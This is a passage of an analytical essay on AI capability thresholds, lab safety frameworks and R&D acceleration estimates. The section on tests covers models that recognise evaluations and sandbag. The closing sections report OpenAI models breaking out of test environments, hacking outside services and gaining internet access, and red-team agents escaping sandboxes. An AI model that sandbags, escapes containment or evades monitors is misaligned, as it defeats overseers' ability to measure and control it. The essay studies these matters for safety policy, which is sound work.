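| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days |

In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Others have since mostly estimated that horizons double around every four months.

These differences matter to anyone who sets a threshold in advance. A model that can do 16-hour tasks needs about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. That takes ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and almost two years if it doubles every seven months. Nobody can yet check whether the faster rate holds for the longest tasks, because the tasks METR used to establish it are too easy for the newest models.

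### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's results are less useful to a programmer's employer than the time horizon suggests, because real work is messier than METR's tasks. Citing internal data from OpenAI and Google, he contends that agents handle much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing.

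OpenAI's figures give him some support. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably under four hours in October, although METR had already put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more in the spring.

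The two measures aren't directly comparable, however. OpenAI counts what agents complete on their own, so an agent that needs a single hint may count as failing. Its staff may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's evidence shows that METR's horizon poorly predicts unaided work in a real laboratory, but METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly.

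An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Anyone grading the agents as "researchers" would have to decide how much each kind of work counts.

#### The research intern

OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September 2026, before it published these results. Its definition allows for human direction and includes some tasks of a few days, but it sets no required success rate. A system that completes 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks doesn't qualify if an intern has to finish most day-long tasks unaided. The claim is more plausible if people may correct the system as it works, as they do with human interns. OpenAI based the judgement on its own measurements, and no outside body seems to have checked it.

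The next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, is harder to define. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI's description of a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". That wording arguably covers both a model that suggests one useful experiment and one that runs the whole research programme.

The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites OpenAI staff who said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mainly from humans. Researchers also thought they were still better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one doubted that this would last. Over the period OpenAI measured, the agents' work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has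 risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14. More agent activity doesn't translate directly into faster progress, although some of the benefit may not have reached finished models yet.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents do about as much as 100 without them, or roughly 1.7 times as much per person. This figure comes only from a survey, but it is much lower than the estimates Anthropic's staff have given.

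### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic tries to measure directly how much of a real job a model does. Its R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research work into levels by Claude's share of it. At level AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February.

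Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which let it grade far more work than people could read. But a model may overrate work by related models, or mistake a confident summary for leadership. Anthropic could check for these errors by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and publishing how often their ratings matched the model's.

A percentage of "work" also depends on the unit. If Claude leads three short tasks in a ten-task project, and those three would have taken a person 5 of the project's 100 hours, Claude's share is 30% by number of tasks and 5% by hours. It could be lower still if tasks are weighted by importance, since an important step such as choosing the right project may take only an afternoon.

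Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, extrapolates from the trend that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of it, which seems doubtful given how uneven OpenAI's results are. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

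### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for the overall result of all this work, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, though still less than twofold. In November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

The August finding was a closer call than it appeared. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

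The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it for over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

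Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, it is unclear whether the pace of progress has doubled. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even the highest is well below the floor of five times the trend that Anterola and colleagues propose.

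When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Anthropic's threshold uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If that earlier rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6 times.

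Anthropic must also consider it plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

#### What a doubling requires of researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she gives her personal view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

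In Anthropic's example, a year of doubled progress means a gain of 81× instead of the usual 9× (3× from computing power and 3× from better methods). If computing power still grows only 3×, better methods must supply the other 27×, which is three normal years of improvement. Improving methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so tripling the pace takes about nine times (3²) as much labour. She then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times.

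That is close to the result of informal polls at Anthropic, where staff using its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. Cotra's calculation doesn't make that evidence much stronger, because it assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress and works out what would follow.

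#### The evidence outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster too.

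His second reason is serious, since faster progress at other companies would worsen the risks that worried METR. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the most important part of the question. METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

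Outsiders can test the benchmark trend only with models that Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking at those alone could argue that the pace was unchanged except for one jump, at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's own estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 times by adding newer models that the public couldn't use.

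## Whether a developer can show that a model is below a threshold

When tests are inconclusive, whether a company releases a model with safeguards can depend on the burden of proof. Suppose that, after all the tests, experts still see a 20% chance that a model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. A company that adds safeguards only after someone has shown that the model has this ability will release it without them, while one that adds them unless the ability has been ruled out will include them.

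The burden of proof determines how likely it must be that a model is dangerous before the company acts. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $500 million of harm if the model is dangerous (both figures are invented). The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of danger exceeds 4%. A catastrophe would do more harm, so an even smaller chance would justify them, which is a good reason to make the developer show that its model is below the threshold.

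When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy put the burden on the company to show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic had to apply stronger protections to any model that reached a threshold and to any that it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" one.

### Proving that an ability is missing

A developer can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that nobody can rule out that it has. Anthropic uses different tests for the two firm conclusions. A "rule-out" test sets a low bar, and a model that misses it presumably lacks the ability. A "rule-in" test sets a high bar, and a model that clears it probably has the ability. On one pair of biology tasks, a score below 50% counts against the need for ASL-3 protections, a score above 80% counts in favour, and a score in between means more testing is needed. A model that clears only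 the low bar hasn't demonstrated a dangerous ability, but the test can no longer rule one out.

Success on a task is usually stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a task can do it, unless it cheated or found the answer online, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right prompt, tools or training. In early 2026 Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make a piece of code run faster. Its best result with the standard harness was a 190-fold speed-up, slightly less than Anthropic would expect from a human expert in 8 hours. With an experimental harness, the same model reached 427-fold, well past the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

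Accidents can also hide an ability. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in 2025, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of carrying out long chains of searches and calculations. On the affected biology questions, it scored below o3, an older model. OpenAI disclosed the change, but anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken a technical fault for a lack of ability.

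Refusals cause a similar problem, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. If such a model got 50% of the questions right, OpenAI would treat its score as 80%. This keeps refusals from making the model look less capable than it is, but it doesn't account for wrong answers that a better prompt would have corrected.

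### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have several times applied stronger safeguards to a model without claiming to know that it needed them. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on mixed evidence. In a trial, people who used the model wrote better plans, and biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte saw substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But the model still made errors that would have stopped many people, and it beat experts on only 17 of 33 knowledge questions, short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its level for concern. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't.

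Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether Anthropic's tests supported that decision. It points out that most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk had saturated, with models scoring far above human experts. Such benchmarks could no longer rule out danger, but they also gave little reason to think a novice with the model could do the practical work.

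In July 2025 OpenAI graded ChatGPT agent High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its previous models were already close to High and that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, judged the agent similar to o3 on OpenAI's tests, and SecureBio largely agreed for tasks that needed little searching. But on ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company couldn't be sure the agent was dangerous.

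OpenAI gave its first High grade in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that they required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. OpenAI called passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because its simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. It therefore said that it couldn't rule out High, not that the model had reached it. Three months earlier, OpenAI had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High and predicted that models would cross the threshold soon.

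GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the consistency test. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High, scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102 and could easily be luck. The two models may have differed more clearly on the simulated networks.

According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high'", a stronger claim than OpenAI's documentation made. The safeguards were the same either way, so the difference did not matter to customers, but it matters to anyone who uses the levels to track progress. A precautionary grade shows when tests could no longer rule out an ability, which may be well before the ability appears.

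A precautionary grade also tends to become permanent. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 in August 2025 as it had for ChatGPT agent, then treated later models in the series as High in biology too. This is reasonable because a new model is rarely much weaker than the one before, but it means the grade no longer distinguishes between those models.

Precaution is easier when the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. If the safeguards don't yet exist for a threshold that a model might have crossed, the developer has to delay the model to be equally cautious, and it will be more tempted to accept weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

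### Trials with people

An uplift trial gives one group a model and a control group only the internet, then compares their work. When a threshold is defined by how much a model helps someone, such a trial is the most direct evidence of whether the model is below it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic.

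In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for people using Opus 4, an uplift of about 2.5 times. It had previously classed an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of at least 5 times as a significant additional risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution was justified because the groups were small. At the ends of the reported ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 times (76% against 12%).

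#### The expert trials

Anthropic has also run trials in which people with doctorate-level expertise write a protocol for a difficult virology task. For Claude Opus 4.5, it registered two warning signals in advance: an uplift of more than 2 times, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The table combines Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 and the earlier models with its figures for Opus 4.6.

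| Model | Days allowed | Average score (maximum 1) | Uplift over control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | 0.403 | 1.32× | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668 | 1.97× | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | Not stated | 6.6 |

Opus 4.5's uplift of 1.97 times is too close to the signal of 2 times to show much by itself. It implies that the control group's average score was about 0.34, so the group with the model would have reached the signal if its average had been 0.01 higher. The text of the system cards doesn't give the number of participants or a confidence interval for these trials, so readers can't tell how much the figure might change if the trial were repeated.

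Another difficulty is that when uplift is expressed as a ratio, the control group's score limits how high it can be. Since nobody can score above 1, a control group that scores 0.34 limits the uplift to about 2.9 times, and one that scores over 0.5 makes a doubling impossible. The control group for Opus 4.5 had four days instead of two and scored higher than the one for Opus 4, which lowered the maximum possible uplift.

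The lower score for Opus 4.6 probably doesn't mean the model was less useful than its predecessor. The group using it had a day less, and Anthropic says differences in conditions may explain some of the gap. The same document gives Opus 4.5's score as 0.61, not 0.668, without explaining the revision. If a change in the trial's conditions can affect the score more than a new generation of model does, the trial isn't precise enough to show which side of a nearby threshold a model is on.

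Anthropic also made one of the warning signals harder to set off. For Opus 4.6, it required fewer than 1.8 critical failures instead of fewer than 4.5. Anthropic had concluded, after consulting experts, that the lower figure better reflects the difficulty of turning a written protocol into practical work. This is plausible, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, but the company made the change after seeing earlier results. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of a later assessment, reports that the group using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have set off the old signal but not the new one.

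In a separate trial, Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists with doctorates into two groups and asked them to write reports on new biological methods. The group that had a model scored about twice as high. But the graders didn't broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the higher threshold. This shows why a ratio needs an absolute standard beside it, since a score can double and still be too low.

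#### The randomized trial with novices

All these trials grade written work, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of practical tasks. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted the tasks over eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The others could use only the internet.

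Of the 77 people with the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 without them. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as likely with the AI models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

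The result is fairly good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, and weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual two-sided test. People with the models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models may have helped in ways the main result doesn't show.

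The trial also suggests that a model helps people less when they lack skill in using it. Participants struggled to get accurate answers to some technical questions, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Tests for a threshold about novices should account for this lack of skill, though real attackers might become more skilled with practice. No comparable trial of the much stronger models of 2026 seems to have appeared.

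### Ten runs on a cyber range

Testing cyber abilities is cheaper because a model can attack a simulated network without human participants. In a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2. Comparing such scores requires knowing how much they could differ by chance.

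A common way to estimate this is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, which gives an interval of about 6–51%. Suppose one model completes 3 of 10 runs and another completes 6. Their intervals are about 11–60% and 31–83%. These overlap, so ten runs don't firmly establish which model is better, although the one with more successes probably is. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur more than a third of the time if the two models were equally capable. With 50 runs each and the same success rates, the intervals would be about 19–44% and 46–72%, and would no longer overlap.

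If a model fails every run, the upper end of the interval is z²/(n + z²), which is 28% for ten runs. A developer would need about 73 failed runs in a row to bring it down to 5%.

Some common methods understate this uncertainty. OpenAI calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's existing attempts, and warns that they can be too narrow when a model nearly always fails or succeeds. Resampling ten failures can only produce ten failures, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

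More runs would narrow the interval for this network but would not show how the model would do on other networks. Anterola and colleagues call the range the best public proxy for the abilities in the companies' cyber thresholds, but say it does not directly estimate success at cybercrime. For example, every run begins from the same point of entry, while a real attacker has to find one.

### Models that recognise tests

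More runs also won't correct a low score if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, might lead a model to perform better, or to "sandbag", meaning to do worse on purpose. A developer that wants to show that a model lacks an ability has to consider the possibility of sandbagging.

The simplest way to measure test awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. Researchers can also show the model a mixture of tests and real conversations and ask which is which. A model that labels 80% of tests correctly but also labels 60% of real conversations as tests mostly has a tendency to answer "test". A third method is to change the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5 by inhibiting its internal representations of being tested.

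Counting how often models write that they are being tested probably underestimates how often they recognize a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but further analysis inside and outside Anthropic suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. A falling rate may therefore mean that models recognize tests less often, or only that they mention it less.

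Recognising tests could make a model score far below its actual capability. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 60% of the time when it doesn't realise it is in a test, but only 10% of the time when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured success rate is 20% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%). If it mentions its suspicion in half the runs where it has one, testers can discard those runs. The success rate in the remaining runs is still only about 27%, because in two-thirds of them the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

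These figures are invented, and a model that holds back this much would be an extreme case. Evaluation awareness makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though it does not show that any particular low score is wrong. The evidence is weakest for the models that are best at spotting tests, which are likely to be the most capable ones.

### Ways to strengthen the case

Developers can reply in several ways, including by letting outsiders run the tests. CAISI and AISI both tested Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic reports that CAISI used tens of millions of tokens on cyber tests over one week and found previously unknown flaws in real software. A success like this by outside testers is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because criminals may have months after release to work out how to use the model.

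Better elicitation helps more directly, and extra training on the task makes it harder for a model to hide an ability, but the results are still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Because some doubt remains, developers have reason to leave a safety margin below the threshold. The experimental harness improved Opus 4.6's coding result by a factor of about 2.2, so a smaller margin would not have covered that change alone. Wide margins are also harder to keep as models approach a threshold. After testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had less and less room to rule out that a model had reached the company's higher biological threshold.

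Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It asked them whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do so. Anthropic contacted the other five, found that they had misread the question or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 out of 16. Following up with them was sensible, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who thought it unlikely, so the follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers.

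Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but admitted that it was in a "gray zone" where it was hard to clearly rule out that the model had crossed it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

Anthropic responded to the doubt by publishing a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. A safety case of this kind can accept that the model might be able to do harm and argue instead that it has no tendency to, or that monitoring would catch harmful behavior in time. For misuse by people, the developer can argue that its filters would block dangerous requests.

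Arguments that rely on safeguards also need evidence. Anthropic's cyber safeguards stopped all 50 attempts by a model without special access, but the upper end of the Wilson interval for the success rate was still about 7%. The attempts were also five at each of ten operations, which makes them less informative than 50 unrelated ones. A more skilled attacker might get past filters that stopped the testers, much as a better harness can reveal an ability that testers missed. But a developer that relies on its safeguards has reason to keep watching for such attacks and to repair what fails, which it may not do if it wrongly concludes that the model is harmless.

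## Whether thresholds bind the companies that write them

A threshold can push a company to do safety work it would otherwise put off. It can also stop the company from training or releasing a model, which is what most people mean by a binding rule. There is good evidence that thresholds have made companies work harder on safeguards, but very little that any threshold has stopped a training run or a release.

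### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures did not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). At first, the policy allowed an exception based on rivals' actions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

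In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, as GovAI recounts. It could now lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would press the US government to regulate. The pause commitment therefore depended on what competitors did, but this condition was in a footnote and many readers missed it.

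Anthropic doesn't seem to have paused training under this rule, but the rule did change what its staff worked on. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he believes Anthropic's models would be easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) for help with biological and chemical weapons without something very like the policy. Pressure from the policy led researchers to prioritize new filters. Staff in many departments then had to build the filters into products, keep them cheap and decide which customers to exempt.

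Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, but his account isn't all flattering. He is unsure whether the filters were worth so much effort, and he worries that the focus on preventing model theft drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

Anthropic also eased its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic reasoned in its changelog that novices seeking a weapon were more likely to get at an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, though it was also convenient for Anthropic. According to Karnofsky, some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic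 in the time it had.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It had applied safeguards when it couldn't rule out a danger, but this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Federal policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels, since RAND describes its top security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

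Anthropic gave up the commitment when it began to look as if it might have to keep it. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or making a comparable sacrifice, and he didn't think Anthropic should do that while others carried on.

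Karnofsky calls the change a correction of design flaws, and one of those flaws is serious. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could lead to a long pause, a company with ambiguous results has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. Karnofsky felt this incentive was already distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Removing the pause makes it easier for a company to declare honestly that a model has crossed a threshold, but the declaration then has less effect on what the company must do.

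Version 3.0 dropped the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model it had struggled to show was below that threshold. The new version kept only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of research. This deletion looks particularly convenient, but it saved Anthropic little work on Opus 4.6. Crossing the lower threshold would mainly have required a written case that the risks were acceptable, and Anthropic had published a report of that kind anyway. The deletion could save more work on later models.

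#### The critics and the replies

Many readers had taken the pause as a promise. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The same commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, because the decision ultimately depends on whether its leaders want to pause. Another says that people chose careers because of the promise. A third points to the fortunes that Anthropic's leaders stood to make from its stock market listing.

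Karnofsky replies that he always expected drastic revisions and has seen few specifics about who promised what. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Both sides seem partly right, because the policy allowed revisions but readers could still reasonably rely on its most prominent commitment.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. GovAI's reviewers were also negative at first, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer an open change to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

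#### The versions that followed

By August 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. In April it added that it might pause even where the policy didn't require a pause, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed access to the unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

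Anthropic also reworded its AI research threshold twice. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), released in April, changed the test to a doubling of the pace expected without significant help from AI, if the trend "could" lead to further acceleration. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must be "likely".

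The July wording is harder to meet, and it took effect shortly before Anthropic reported an acceleration that it privately estimated at just under twofold. The timing is grounds for suspicion, but Anthropic declared the harder threshold met in November, when it could have kept arguing that the evidence was unclear. That declaration committed it mostly to security projects, monitoring and reports, so it is only weak evidence that the company would declare a threshold crossed if doing so meant stopping.

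### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework has an exception similar to the one Anthropic adopted in 2024. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the reduction and remain more protective than the other developer.

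Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Suppose that OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI might argue that criminals will use the rival's model anyway, and relax its own filters until they stop only 70%. If a third company then releases a model with no filters, OpenAI and the rival could both weaken theirs again.

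OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any such adjustment by the start of December 2026. The duty to acknowledge one is a safeguard, because outsiders would at least learn when the company had lowered its requirements.

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. A capability threshold is supposed to lead to this kind of pause, and OpenAI acted before it was sure Astra had reached Critical.

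But OpenAI had begun stopping work before then. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI says it immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code. A containment failure prompted this pause, and the company could see that failure without grading a model.

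The causes of the next pause are harder to separate. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says these steps followed the July incident and the early evidence about Astra. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company insists its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach.

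That is plausible, though a company would rather describe a pause as planned than as forced by an accident. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it slowed down to take the time it needed to meet its security standards. The breach had shown that its research environments weren't secure enough, and a possible Critical grade made that weakness more dangerous. A successful attack on real companies is also evidence of hacking ability, so the incident may have influenced the grade.

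OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, graded Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This is the clearest case of a capability level shaping a release, since OpenAI would probably have given customers more of those functions if it had graded the model lower.

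However, the grade didn't keep Astra off the market, because the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote the safeguard requirements when the model was nearly finished, then judged that it had met them. A rule like that can delay a company until it writes the requirements, but the company still decides how strict they are.

#### The September pause and the shelved release

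In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, and announced the resumption on 23 October.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and blocked internet access. It says none of the routes let agents escape easily while hiding from its monitors.

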